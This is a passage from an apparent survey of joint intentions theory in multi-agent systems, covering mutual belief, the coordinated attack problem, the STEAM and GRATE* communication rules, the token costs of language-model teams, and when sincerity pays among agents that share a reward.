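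BEL works the same way, because the worlds that an agent considers possible all belong to the model. This is how Smith and Cohen get mutual belief in everyone's sincerity from a single axiom. Likewise, if a model contains no course of events in which a message is lost, its agents have common knowledge that messages arrive. To represent a courier that worries the network might lose a message, a modeller has to add a course of events in which it does, even if the network never actually loses one.

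A designer who leaves such cases out of a model needs a reason to think that real agents leave them out too. Halpern and Moses take two possible reasons from the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall. People can have common knowledge because they belong to the same community or because they are present together at an event. Licensed drivers, for example, have common knowledge of what a red light means because they belong to the same community. Programs that one company has built to work together resemble these drivers, since their designer can give them all the same rules in advance. A shop's program and an independent courier's program may have no such shared background, and sending messages is a poor substitute for being present together.

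### The assumptions behind an INFORM

Smith and colleagues were more explicit about their assumptions than the 1996 paper had been. To analyse the conversation policies of KAoS, they assumed that:

- the agents are sincere, and each believes that the other is sincere;
- the transport mechanism is reliable, and each agent believes that it is;
- the agents always know which conversation policy they are using and which state of it they are in;
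- they share an ontology, meaning a common set of concepts, and use the same symbols for the same objects.

A shop and a courier can agree that a parcel has been "delivered" and still have different beliefs about where it is, if the shop takes the word to mean "in the customer's hands" and the courier takes it to mean "at the local depot".

Even with all these assumptions, Smith and colleagues conclude only that the hearer will believe that the speaker believes p. The hearer may not believe p, because it may have information the speaker lacks, such as a complaint from the customer.

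Pynadath and Tambe avoid this gap because their agents know that a sender who is certain of something is right about it. If D is true, no agent's observations can rule it out, so the shop can't have conclusive evidence against the report. Smith and colleagues allow honest mistakes, so they would also have to assume that the courier is never wrong about its deliveries and that both agents mutually believe this. Alternatively, the shop could reply that it believes D, as in Smith and Cohen's account.

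Another weakness of the list is that it stops after one level of belief. It includes each agent's belief that the other is sincere, but not each agent's belief that the other believes this. The minimum result of an INFORM is *mutual* belief that the speaker believes p, which requires all the levels. If Smith and colleagues meant the assumptions as axioms, as their proofs require, then all the levels follow, and they didn't need to add that each agent believes the assumptions. If they meant them as facts about two particular agents, the list is too short.

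Smith and Cohen's theorems rely on the network even more. Their results on what an assertion reveals, and on forming and dissolving a team, all assume *common knowledge* that the agents have exchanged certain messages. Pynadath and Tambe derive that common knowledge from perfect delivery. Smith and Cohen mention reliable channels in one sentence after their first theorem and don't discuss what happens when channels are unreliable.

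### The coordinated attack problem

The computer scientist Jim Gray posed the standard problem about unreliable channels in 1978. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if it attacks alone. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who normally takes an hour to cross the valley but may get lost or be captured. On this night the messenger gets through every time. How long do the generals need to agree on an attack?

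The two generals can never agree. General A sends "Let's attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A won't attack without knowing that it arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. The acknowledgement also arrives, but B doesn't know this. B realizes that A won't attack without it, so B needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the general who sent the latest message is always unsure whether it arrived.

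A short proof shows that no other exchange of messages would help. Suppose some plan guarantees a joint attack, and consider the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. It can't be zero, because without any message B has no reason to attack. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived, and so would attack even if it had not. Since the plan guarantees that they attack together, the other general would then also attack without having received it. The generals would therefore attack after one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

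Halpern and Moses turned this into a general result about common knowledge. They assume that messages can stop arriving at any time, and that an agent that receives nothing must consider it possible that none of its own recent messages arrived. They proved that, under these assumptions, a successful exchange of messages creates no common knowledge. Anything that is common knowledge afterwards would also have been common knowledge at that time if no message had arrived.

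The proof relies on the fact that if φ is common knowledge, every member knows that it is. So if one member can't tell two situations apart, φ is common knowledge in both or in neither. When some messages arrive, the member that didn't receive the last one can't tell this course of events from another in which that message never arrived, so the same facts are common knowledge in both. Repeating the argument removes the messages one by one, which shows that the same facts are common knowledge as when no messages arrive.

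The theorem still allows new common knowledge that would arise without any messages. For example, if the generals have perfectly synchronized clocks, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock.

Halpern and Moses apply the theorem to the generals by also proving that a guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge of the attack. Under a correct plan, a general attacks only when the other does too. So whenever they attack, both know that they are both attacking, and by the induction rule this is common knowledge. If no messages arrive, the generals don't attack, so they have no common knowledge of an attack. By the theorem, they can't have this common knowledge when messages do arrive either.

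Even if the generals don't have to attack at the same moment, no plan over the same unreliable channel can guarantee that if one attacks, the other will *eventually* attack. The theorem about common knowledge also holds when every message is sure to arrive but may take any length of time. Halpern and Moses argue that practical systems always have some uncertainty about timing, so strictly speaking they never gain new common knowledge. The same is true of people, since the muddy children can't be sure that they all took in their father's words at the same instant.

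### What this means for a team

Halpern states the most damaging consequence for joint intentions theory in *A computer scientist looks at game theory*. However many messages arrive, the generals never have common knowledge that any message has arrived. Smith and Cohen's theorem about forming a team requires common knowledge of messages, so the theorem, though still true, never applies to agents communicating over an unreliable network.

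The definition of a JPG requires only mutual belief, which can be mistaken. Suppose the two generals mutually believe, wrongly, that messengers always get through. After one successful delivery, they mutually believe that they will attack at dawn, and they do. But if the enemy captures the messenger, A has the same beliefs as if the message had arrived, and attacks alone. So a shop and a courier who overestimate the reliability of their network can form a team by sending messages over it, but they can't if they know it is unreliable.

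Halpern and Moses think that such overconfidence can be harmless. R2 could believe that its message is common knowledge as soon as it sends the message, and D2 could believe this as soon as the message arrives. R2 would then be wrong for at most ε seconds. Distributed databases have a similar period in which some sites have recorded a transaction and others haven't. Halpern and Moses call a set of beliefs internally knowledge consistent if no agent will ever receive information that contradicts it. They say that under reasonable conditions, agents with such beliefs can act as if they had common knowledge. This works for short delays that nobody can detect, but not for a lost delivery report, because the courier will find out that something is wrong when the shop asks where the parcel is.

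Agents can also accept a known risk of failure. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum's *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026) studies an algorithm by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch in which the generals exchange messages for a fixed number of rounds, R. One general secretly picks a random number from 1 to R and includes it in its messages. Each general keeps a count that goes up as it learns more about what the other knows, and attacks only if its count reaches the secret number. The two counts never differ by more than one, so one general attacks alone only if the secret number equals the higher count, which has a chance of at most 1 in R. This limit holds whichever messages the enemy intercepts, as long as the enemy can't read them.

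Varghese and Lynch had shown that no algorithm could get the risk below 1 in R + 1. Lehnherr and Rajsbaum closed this small gap by proving that 1 in R is the best possible, so ten rounds can reduce the risk of a lone attack to 10 percent, and a hundred rounds to 1 percent. They also proved that the counts correspond to finite levels of "everyone knows that everyone knows". These levels are useful here, although they never add up to certainty. Joint intentions theory can't make use of them, because in its logic the agents either mutually believe something or don't.

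### Beliefs at the time of acting

Friedenberg and Halpern (2023), in *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, dispute that a team needs mutual belief, which they call common belief. They name Levesque and colleagues' paper and *Teamwork* among the works that treat it as necessary.

In their main example, General Y finds an enemy camp that her forces are too weak to attack. She has to move on, but she knows that General Z will pass by at noon the next day. As her training recommends, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, Y receives a false report that the enemy has captured Z. At noon Z arrives, learns of the traps and attacks. The enemy runs into the traps and loses.

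Friedenberg and Halpern say that Y and Z clearly defeated the enemy jointly. But Y and Z never mutually believed that they were doing so. Before noon Z didn't know there was an enemy, and from 11:30 on Y thought Z wasn't coming.

The two generals had the right beliefs when they acted. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack. When Z attacked, he believed that Y had set the traps and had believed, when she did so, that he would attack. Friedenberg and Halpern call this time-stamped common belief. For each agent i, they choose a time t(i) in each course of events. Eᵗψ means that every agent i in the group believes ψ at t(i), and Cᵗψ means that Eᵗψ, EᵗEᵗψ and all further levels hold. Halpern and Moses had defined a similar notion in 1990, but theirs uses the same clock reading for every agent.

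If Y sets one group of traps to the south and later another to the west, no single time covers both actions. Action-stamped common belief therefore covers every moment at which an agent is acting for the group. Eᵃψ means that whenever any member carries out part of the group's plan, that member believes ψ, and Cᵃψ is the infinite nesting of Eᵃ. The group's membership can also change over time. Firefighters who arrive at a burning building an hour apart can work jointly, although the first to arrive don't know who will come later.

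#### The rescue robot

Friedenberg and Halpern argue that a robot with the wrong theory could put lives at risk. In their example, an earthquake has collapsed a large building. The rescuers could wait a week for a heavy machine that can lift the roof, but the incident commander sends them in to stabilize it so that a smaller robot can remove it piece by piece. Stabilizing the roof makes it more dangerous for the rescuers to leave before the robot has finished. The commander expects the robot in two to three hours, but it takes nearly eight.

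When the robot arrives, the commander gives it the full plan and tells it that the rescuers have done their part. If the robot requires mutual belief, it has to consider that the rescuers may have given up on it by now. That possibility rules out mutual belief, so the robot won't start and everyone waits a week. If the robot requires only action-stamped common belief, it starts at once, because the rescuers expected it when they stabilized the roof and what they think now doesn't matter.

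The example depends on what counts as the rescuers' part. Friedenberg and Halpern count only the work on the roof. But the plan also needs the rescuers to stay inside until the robot has finished, and people who think no robot is coming might try to leave. If staying inside is part of the plan, the rescuers are acting for the group the whole time and need the right beliefs throughout, so the robot would have the same doubt as before. In the convoy, both drivers are always acting, so action-stamped common belief requires at least as much as ordinary mutual belief.

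Action-stamped common belief also needs reliable messages, as Friedenberg and Halpern acknowledge, although it doesn't require the generals to believe things at the same time. If Y thinks the enemy may catch her soldier, and Z attacks only if the soldier reaches him, she can't be sure that Z will attack.

#### What the theorems prove

Friedenberg and Halpern also claim that action-stamped common belief is, "in a sense", both necessary and sufficient for joint behavior. To explain what they mean, they describe two crooks, Jasper and Horace, who independently decide to rob the same bank on the same day. Each knows how to disable only half of the security systems. By luck they disable different halves, and both get away with a fortune without ever learning of the other. Friedenberg and Halpern say this isn't joint behavior, because neither crook acted in the belief that the other would do his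 part.

Let χ be the proposition that every member of the group does its part whenever it is supposed to. Their condition for joint behavior, which they call JB, is that at every moment of every course of events in the model, any member who is acting for the group believes χ. They prove two theorems about it:

- **Theorem 7.1:** if JB holds in a model, then Cᵃχ holds at every moment in that model.
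- **Theorem 7.2:** if Cᵃχ holds at every moment in a model, then JB holds in it.

Theorem 7.2 is immediate, because JB is the first level of Cᵃχ. Theorem 7.1 follows in the same way as the result about axioms. By JB, Eᵃχ is true everywhere in the model, including at every moment that an acting member considers possible. Each member who acts therefore believes Eᵃχ, which makes EᵃEᵃχ true everywhere too, and so on. Friedenberg and Halpern note that the proofs don't depend on what χ is, so any proposition that members always believe when they act is action-stamped common belief.

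The infinite levels thus come from requiring JB *everywhere in the model*. Suppose Z thinks that Y might be a reckless general who sets traps whether or not she expects anyone to attack. In fact, Y expects Z to attack, and Z is sure that the traps are there. Each does their part believing that the other will do theirs, which is what Jasper and Horace lacked. But Z isn't sure that Y believed χ, so the second level fails. JB fails too, though only in a course of events that never happens. Theorem 7.1 is correct, but it shows only that two agents who act jointly must have infinitely many levels of belief if everyone takes for granted that nobody acts without believing χ.

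The weaker kind of belief also lacks some of what Levesque and colleagues wanted. At 11:30 Y concludes that the attack is impossible. A member of a team with a JPG would then have to try to make this mutually believed. But JB doesn't require Y to tell anyone, so Z can't infer anything from her silence. This does no harm in the example because Y has already done her part. If she were still supposed to guard a bridge at noon, Z would need to know that she had left.

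### Does acting together require common knowledge?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about people. *Concessive Joint Action* (Miki 2022) lists Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert, John Searle and Raimo Tuomela among those who hold that participants in a joint action must have common knowledge of their shared intention. These philosophers disagree about much else, including whether a shared intention reduces to individual ones.

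Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, objects that reductionist philosophers such as Bratman have mostly taken the common knowledge condition for granted. He argues that people without common knowledge can still be jointly responsible for what they do and treat each other as partners, not merely as tools. According to Friedenberg and Halpern, his counterexample involves someone who wrongly thinks that the others don't share his intention, but expects them to act in a way that suits it. For instance, Kate and Dan might both intend to make dinner together, and they can still cook it even if Kate thinks Dan is only using up his tomatoes. In *An account of Boeschian cooperative behaviour*, Blomberg argues that either the condition is unnecessary or reductionists have failed to explain intentional joint action.

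Friedenberg and Halpern find Blomberg's counterexample convincing, but reply that it doesn't affect their theorems. The theorems require beliefs about what the others will do, not about why, so it is enough that Kate believes Dan will make the lasagna.

Levesque and colleagues can't give this reply, because Kate doesn't believe that Dan *has* the goal of making dinner, so she and Dan have no mutual goal and therefore no JPG. They do argue for the mutual belief condition, using the example of a convoy in which each missing level of belief gives the drivers another way to lose each other. This explains why agents would want mutual belief when they have to rely on each other for a long time. It doesn't show that people need mutual belief to act together, and Kate and Dan seem to be acting together without it.

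Kirk Ludwig makes a broader objection in *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality*. He argues that Bratman's account, which includes common knowledge among its conditions, describes only one variety of collective action and has features that shared intention in general doesn't need. Friedenberg and Halpern reply to his earlier work that he is discussing a wider class of activities. They agree that in some kinds of cooperation, people do their part without being sure that the others will. For example, three neighbours might each start clearing snow from a shared road in the hope that the rest will join in. This reply settles the dispute by limiting JB to one strict kind of joint behavior, so a designer still has to decide whether a particular task is of that kind.

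Friedenberg and Halpern also mention a proposal by Olivier Roy and Anne Schwenkenbecher to replace common knowledge with "pooled" knowledge, which is related to what the members would know if they combined all their information. Under this proposal, pooled knowledge would lead some rational member to step forward and coordinate the rest. Friedenberg and Halpern leave open the question of when this would produce action-stamped common belief.

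Another response is to change the definition of common knowledge. Halpern and Moses had to explain how people and computers coordinate every day if common knowledge is necessary for coordination but impossible to get. They answered that most tasks need only weaker states, such as everyone coming to know something within ε seconds of each other. Gonczarowski and Moses (2023), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, instead trace the problem to the traditional definition, which requires all members to gain common knowledge at the same instant. They propose a definition that requires equally strong mutual knowledge without simultaneity, and give a new induction rule for it that involves checking only a simple condition for each agent. Joint intentions theory could probably adopt a definition like this without losing much, because a shop and a courier have to agree that the parcel has arrived before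 they stop but don't have to stop at the same instant.

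## What it costs a team to reach mutual belief

Even when every message arrives, sending one takes time and bandwidth, and in hostile territory it can put the team at risk. In the parcel exchange, two of the four messages serve only to end the team, since the parcel is already on the doorstep. Joint intentions theory requires the team to reach mutual belief regardless of these drawbacks, because its definitions have no term for them.

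The theory requires members to be committed to reaching mutual belief, but it doesn't require them to send a message. Tambe argues in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* that they may choose whichever method uses the fewest resources. Pynadath and Tambe go further and treat mutual belief as having no value of its own, so a team should spend resources on it only if that improves the team's results. In two earlier systems built on the theory, GRATE\* agents report an achieved goal at once, whereas STEAM agents first work out whether the report is worth sending.

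### GRATE\*: report at once

Nicholas Jennings designed GRATE\* for industrial control and tried it on a problem from an electricity network in northern Spain. *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments* (Jennings, 1992) describes a version in which three programs locate faults together. One monitors the network, another works out which area has lost power, and the third diagnoses which piece of equipment has failed.

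An agent that finds the joint goal achieved, unattainable or pointless stops its own work on it and tells all the other members. Jennings also had the agents commit to a shared plan, so they must report when the plan has failed even if the goal is still achievable.

To test these rules, Jennings compared three communities of agents in a simulator that counts time in processing cycles:

- **Responsible** agents follow the GRATE\* rules.
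- **Implicit** agents form no joint intentions, but send each other data that they think the others can use.
- **Selfish** agents form joint intentions as the responsible ones do, but an agent that discovers a problem stops work without telling anyone.

Jennings measured wasted effort as the number of cycles agents spend on a joint task after it has become futile. For example, if a fault turns out at cycle 10 to have been a false alarm and the diagnosis agent keeps working until cycle 15, it has wasted five cycles.

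In the false-alarm test, only the monitoring agent could discover there was no fault. Responsible agents stopped one cycle after it did, because the message took a cycle to reach them. Selfish agents kept working to the end of their tasks, so an early false alarm could waste most of a 68-cycle job. But the implicit agents did exactly as well as the responsible ones, because the monitoring agent knew the others wanted news about the state of the network and sent it anyway.

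The implicit agents did worse when the problem concerned an agent's own work. If the diagnosis agent found it had too little data to finish, it had no new facts about the network to pass on, so it stopped. The monitoring agent would then have gone on checking forever. Jennings cut it off after 80 cycles, so the waste measured in this test partly depends on that cutoff.

Jennings then raised the chance of a problem from 0 to 100 percent, averaging 100 runs at each setting. The responsible community wasted the least effort and the selfish one the most, and the gap widened as problems became more likely.

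The responsible community lost time mainly at the start. It began the joint task at cycle 19 when messages took one cycle to arrive and at cycle 131 when they took fifteen, so each extra cycle of delay held it up by eight cycles. The first implicit agent began at cycle 7 in both cases. Jennings blames the negotiation over who does what and when, which GRATE\* repeats for every joint task. He thinks a designer could shorten it, but still concludes that the overhead may be prohibitive where joint tasks rarely go wrong.

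These experiments are good evidence that reports save work, but weaker evidence that the reports are worth sending. The measure of wasted effort includes only cycles spent on the electrical task, so it leaves out the effort a selfish agent saves by not informing the others. The tests of wasted effort also concern reports of failure, and a report of success might be worth less if the other agents can see the success for themselves.

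### STEAM: report when it pays

Tambe's simulated helicopter pilots, built for military training, originally coordinated using plans that programmers had written for particular situations. The plans kept failing in new ways. In one exercise, a commander finished fighting and flew home, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another, a pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it. Tambe replaced these plans with STEAM, a set of 283 general rules about teamwork. Under STEAM, an agent can end a team activity only by updating its record of what the team mutually believes, which normally requires broadcasting a message.

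With many team activities starting and ending, these broadcasts became a serious burden, so Tambe added a rule for leaving some of them out. Suppose an agent learns that a team activity is over. Let B be the benefit to the team of ending it properly, and define three more quantities:

- τ is the probability that the others don't already know.
- C_mt is the cost of miscoordinated termination, when some members stop and others carry on.
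- C_c is the cost of sending the message.

If the agent sends the message, the team can expect B − C_c. If it stays silent, the team can expect B − τ·C_mt. The agent therefore sends the message exactly when

τ · C_mt > C_c

Suppose a message costs 2 units and a pilot has just reached a waypoint in clear weather. The others have probably seen this too, so let τ be 0.1. If a mix-up about the waypoint would cost 10 units, the expected loss from silence is 0.1 × 10 = 1, and the pilot says nothing. In fog τ might rise to 0.5, making the expected loss 5, so the pilot reports. If the pilot sees enemy tanks in clear weather, τ is still 0.1, but a mix-up might cost 100 units. The expected loss is then 10, so the pilot reports. STEAM agents make the same choices in all three cases, although they use only the values low, medium and high. Programmers supply the costs, and STEAM estimates τ partly by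 assuming that teammates in the same place can see the same things.

Sometimes an agent isn't sure whether the activity should end. A tank near the route, for example, may not be a threat, and a false alarm would disrupt the mission. If δ is the probability that the activity should end and C_n is the cost of a false alarm, the rule becomes δ·τ·C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ)·C_n. When δ is low, STEAM can instead warn teammates of a threat to the plan without telling them to abandon it.

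#### Balanced, cautious and reckless teams

Tambe compared three versions of the agents: balanced agents used the rule, cautious agents always communicated, and reckless agents communicated only when a mix-up would be very damaging. In an attack mission with four helicopters, Tambe varied the conditions in six ways, including shared radio channels, a higher penalty for each message and poor visibility. The balanced team completed the mission every time, sending fewer messages when the penalty was higher and more when visibility was poor. The cautious team did too, but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages. The reckless team failed. In normal conditions, it got stuck on the way to the battle position because one message was never sent.

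The overhead of caution grew with the size of the team. All the agents shared one workstation, which could not run the cautious team in real time with more than six helicopters in the attack mission, or more than seven in a second mission escorting transports. The reckless team did surprisingly well in the escort mission, succeeding with only one or two messages. Tambe took this as a sign that even the balanced team might be sending too many. But the balanced team, unlike the reckless one, coped when Tambe had the transports arrive late.

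STEAM's silence is harder to reconcile with the theory than Tambe suggests. Its agents follow the theory only when the benefits of sending a message outweigh the drawbacks. In clear weather, for example, the pilot stays silent although there is a 10 percent chance that a teammate hasn't noticed the waypoint. A weak achievement goal doesn't lapse because a message has drawbacks, so the pilots never had a joint persistent goal in the sense of Levesque and colleagues.

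### Two helicopters and a hidden radar

Tambe's experiments don't show how close the balanced team came to its best possible performance. Pynadath and Tambe worked this out for a smaller problem, using the model that derives mutual belief from a single "goal achieved" message. That model subtracts a penalty for each message from the team's reward.

Two helicopters, an escort and a transport, fly along a line of ten steps to a destination. An enemy radar is hidden at one of eight positions, all equally likely. The escort can destroy the radar on reaching it, but the transport can't, and would be shot down if it flew past an active radar at normal height. The transport therefore flies very low, at half speed, until it knows the radar is gone. The team earns a reward for every time step each helicopter spends at the destination, so it earns more if they arrive early.

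When the escort destroys the radar, it has to decide whether to tell the transport. The transport has one chance to see the destruction, with probability λe^(−d(1−λ)), where d is its distance from the radar and λ is the observability of the setting. The transport never sees the destruction at λ = 0 and always sees it at λ = 1. At λ = 0.5 and a distance of two positions, the probability is about 18 percent. Pynadath and Tambe varied both λ and the penalty for sending the message from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, which gives 121 combinations. For each combination, they calculated the expected reward for a team that always reports the destruction, as in GRATE\*, one that never reports it, and two versions of STEAM.

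#### The locally optimal rule

The standard of comparison is a rule derived for an agent that has just learned that the goal is achieved and must decide whether to send a message telling its teammates. The agent considers every course of events that fits what it has observed so far, and every way each could continue. For each one, it calculates how much more reward the team would get if it sends the message now than if it never does. It weights these differences by their probabilities, adds them up, and sends the message if the total is at least the penalty for sending it.

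STEAM's inequality is a rough version of this calculation. It has the same form, but uses a single number, τ, in place of all the situations the teammates might be in, and another, C_mt, in place of everything that might happen next. The full rule distinguishes cases that STEAM treats alike. For example, a report brings the transport to the destination nine steps sooner if the radar was at the first position, but only five steps sooner if it was at the last. A message with a high communication cost may therefore be worth sending in the first case but not in the second.

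The rule is only locally optimal, because it covers one decision at one moment and assumes that nobody will send the message at any other time. Even so, the number of cases grows exponentially with the number of time steps.

#### What each policy lost

The table gives the expected reward that each policy lost compared with the locally optimal one.

| Policy | Largest loss | Mean loss over all settings |
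|---|---|---|
| Always report | 1.000 | 0.161 |
| Never report | 0.700 | 0.160 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.587 | 0.063 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.587 | 0.083 |

Always reporting does worst when sending the message takes 1 off the team's reward and the transport would have seen the destruction anyway, because the message then brings no benefit. Never reporting does worst in the opposite case, where the message takes nothing off the reward and the transport can't see anything. The figure of 0.700 also means that always reporting gains the team at most 0.7 on average, before the deduction for the message. So if the deduction is more than 0.7, never reporting does better than always reporting, however poor the transport's view.

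STEAM's average loss is less than half that of the first two policies in one version and about half in the other. But in any one setting it must either always report or never report, and its losses are largest near the point where it switches. The version with a medium cost of miscoordination also keeps reporting when the transport sees poorly, no matter how high the cost of a message. Tambe had noticed some excessive communication like this in 1997 and treated it as an isolated case. Pynadath and Tambe recreated the conditions and found that STEAM sends too many messages across a range of settings.

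### When mutual belief is not worth the price

If λ is below 1, these helicopters can't count on reaching mutual belief without a message. Even if the transport sees the explosion, the escort doesn't yet know that it did. To always reach mutual belief, the team would therefore have to report every time. In many settings, though, a team following the locally optimal policy sends fewer than one message per mission on average, so in some missions the escort flies on without establishing mutual belief. Pynadath and Tambe conclude that reaching mutual belief is suboptimal in those settings.

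The transport speeds up as soon as it believes that the radar is gone. It doesn't need to know whether the escort knows this, and the escort flies at the same speed whatever the transport believes. Only the first level of belief affects anyone's actions, so a team that works to establish the remaining levels gains nothing. The generals who must attack together differ because each will attack only if sure that the other will. The helicopter result is therefore a counterexample to the view that a team should always reach mutual belief about an achieved goal, but it has little bearing on tasks in which agents must act on what they think others believe.

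#### Waiting to see what the transport does

Pynadath and Tambe also searched all possible policies for the globally optimal one. Under that policy, when observability is high, the escort waits one time step after destroying the radar and watches how far the transport moves. If the transport has sped up, it must have seen the destruction, so the escort doesn't need to send a message. If the transport is still flying low, the escort reports that the radar is destroyed.

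The search produced the escort's method of inferring beliefs from behavior, which nobody had programmed. The method also lets the helicopters reach mutual belief without sending a message. Each can see the other's position, so once the transport speeds up, the escort knows that the transport has the information, and the transport can work out that the escort knows this. The drivers in the convoy do something similar when they watch each other's cars. In this case the theory's requirement of mutual belief was sound, and the waste came from assuming that reaching it takes a message.

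The search for the better policy always took more than 150 minutes, whereas the locally optimal rule never took more than 5 seconds, and the average gain was only 0.011, with a maximum of 0.120. The search soon becomes impractical for larger problems. Pynadath and Tambe prove that finding the best policy for two or more agents with partial information and messages that carry a penalty is NEXP-complete, which means that no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. STEAM's rule takes the same short time regardless of problem size, so it may still be the better choice for a team of sixteen helicopters.

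#### How far the result carries

One domain is enough to show that neither constant reporting nor STEAM's rule is always best, but not how often either fails in practice. The mean losses depend on the range of settings Pynadath and Tambe chose, so the near tie between 0.161 and 0.160 is a coincidence. If they had let the penalty for sending a message run up to 2, the mean loss for constant reporting would have been much higher. The mean loss for silence would have fallen by about half, because silence loses nothing once the penalty exceeds what a message can gain.

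The model also leaves out much of what makes teamwork difficult. It has two agents, one possible message, one decision and a perfect communication channel. Both agents know every probability and reward in advance, which the designers of a real team seldom do. Pynadath and Tambe expect that with many decisions the ranking would be the same and the losses would be larger, but they didn't test this.

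### What messages cost language-model teams

Recent work on teams of language models offers better estimates of the quantity that STEAM calls C_c. These studies estimate it for messages in general, so they don't settle whether an agent should report an achieved goal, but they show the same trade-off.

To reach mutual belief, such teams usually use extra tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *What Should Agents Say?* (2026) attributes the extra tokens to repetition, since one agent's output becomes part of the next agent's input and later agents have to process it again. It recommends that agents share only actions, established facts about the state of the task, and reusable results, and keep their reasoning private. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) counts a message of m tokens as about 2m, because one agent writes it and another reads it. On that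 basis, a chain of five agents that each use 1,000 tokens on their own work, with a 250-token message from each agent to the next, would use 7,000 tokens, 2,000 of them on messages. According to the paper, the fair comparison is with the best single agent that can use the same 7,000 tokens.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team and found overheads of 58 to 515 percent. The team with 58 percent overhead exchanged no messages, so communication doesn't account for all of the overhead. The three that communicated had overheads of at least 263 percent, and the one with the highest overhead averaged 44.3 turns of reasoning, 6.2 times as many as the single agent. The number of turns grew as the number of agents to the power of 1.724, so doubling the agents roughly triples the turns. Success levelled off as messages became more frequent.

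*TeamGym* (2026) reports a similar pattern for message length, using tasks in which each agent holds part of the information. It limited each message to 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens on 29 legal problems, and the largest gains came between 32 and 128. A team that sends very short messages can therefore do much worse, as Tambe's reckless team did, but beyond a certain length extra words help little.

Communication takes time as well as tokens. *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026) models agents that move around and handle objects. An agent that sends a message gives up time it could have used to act, and the message arrives one step late. Pynadath and Tambe's escort, by contrast, can report and fly on in the same step. If reporting took up a step of flight, the escort would have a stronger reason to watch the transport first.

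Researchers who measure a team's communication must still decide how to weigh it against the team's success. *MASBench* (2026) divides a team's score by the number of message tokens, in thousands. A team that scores 40 with 500 tokens then gets an efficiency of 80, and one that scores 80 with 2,000 tokens gets 40. But the second team is better if success matters more than saving tokens. STEAM's rule avoids this problem by comparing the harm and the message directly on one scale, although somebody has to choose the scale.

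*Resource-Efficient Semantic Communication for Heterogeneous Agentic Teams* (2026) takes an approach close to STEAM's. It assigns a penalty to each use of the radio channel and aims to minimize the time a task takes plus the total penalty. In a rescue task, the number of survivors not saved replaces the time. Since the exact problem is again NEXP-complete, each agent compares the immediate value of a message with its penalty. A coded message confirming a survivor's location takes 18 bits, whereas a status report in English takes about 1,480, or 82 times as many. At the same penalty per bit, reporting a survivor might therefore be worthwhile in code but not in English.

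## When agents have reason to be sincere

STEAM's rule for when to send a message does not consider what a member might gain for itself by sending a false one. No such gain is possible in the model that Pynadath and Tambe used to evaluate the rule. They define a team as selfless agents that share one reward, so a lie that hurts a teammate hurts the liar just as much. Smith and Cohen made sincerity an axiom, but agents whose interests align might be sincere without one.

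### Free messages and a shared reward

Pynadath and Tambe prove a result of this kind for free messages, which have no effect on the reward. Suppose each agent can send its teammates everything it observes. Call the policy of always doing so π_Σ, and let π_A be the team's best way of acting on these messages. Theorem 2 states that for any other message policy π′_Σ and action policy π′_A,

V(π_A, π_Σ) ≥ V(π′_A, π′_Σ)

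where V is the team's expected total reward. The alternatives include policies in which agents keep quiet or lie.

The proof shows that an honest team can imitate any other team. Suppose the courier in the other team reports "delivered" at five o'clock whatever has happened, and the shop reacts in some fixed way. In the honest team, the courier sends its true observations. The shop knows the other courier's rule, so it can work out what that courier would have said and do what the other shop would have done. Both teams then act identically and, since sending messages doesn't reduce the reward, earn the same amount. If there is a better way to use the true observations, the honest team can use that instead.

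Over many steps the imitation has to be recursive, because what an agent would have said at one step depends on what it would have heard earlier. The proof therefore rebuilds each agent's imagined history one step at a time. The agent keeps its own observations and replaces its teammates' true messages with the ones they would have sent in the other team. It can do this only because it has received and remembers everyone's observations.

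Honesty also makes such a team easier to plan for. When every agent knows everything the others have observed, a designer can treat the team as a single agent that controls all the actions. Deciding whether the team can reach a given reward is then PSPACE-complete, so an algorithm can do it with memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. When sending messages reduces the team's reward, the same question is NEXP-complete.

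Theorem 2 doesn't imply that every best policy is truthful. Suppose the courier says "not delivered" whenever it has delivered the parcel and "delivered" whenever it hasn't, and the shop knows this. Every report is literally false, but the shop learns as much as it would from true reports, and the team earns the same reward. An agent can also stay silent without reducing the team's reward when its observation wouldn't change what anyone does.

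The theorem also assumes that the designer can choose both what the courier sends and how the shop reacts. If the shop's reactions are already fixed, the courier may do better by lying, even with a shared reward. McEleney (2006), in *Cooperation and sincerity*, gives the example of falsely saying that it's cold to get someone to close the window. Similarly, suppose the parcel is on a wet doorstep, and the shop's program phones customers only about parcels that haven't arrived. Both agents want the customer to bring the parcel in, and the courier can get the shop to phone by falsely reporting "not delivered". By Theorem 2, some honest policy does at least as well. For instance, the courier could report the rain and the shop could phone the customer about it, but someone would have to reprogram the shop first.

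In the dialogue system that McEleney's thesis describes, the computer has the same preferences as its user. A false belief would usually lead the hearer to choose a worse plan, which is also worse for the speaker, though McEleney treats white lies as exceptions. The system therefore assumes that every statement is sincere, so it has fewer hypotheses to consider about what the speaker intends.

Agents with a common payoff may also misunderstand each other if they learn separately. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that a central planner can treat a game with a common payoff as one decision problem, but independent learners can't. There may be several optimal joint policies, and each agent may settle on its part of a different one. If the courier learned the reversed code and the shop learned the ordinary one, the shop would misread every report,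 even though both want the same thing.

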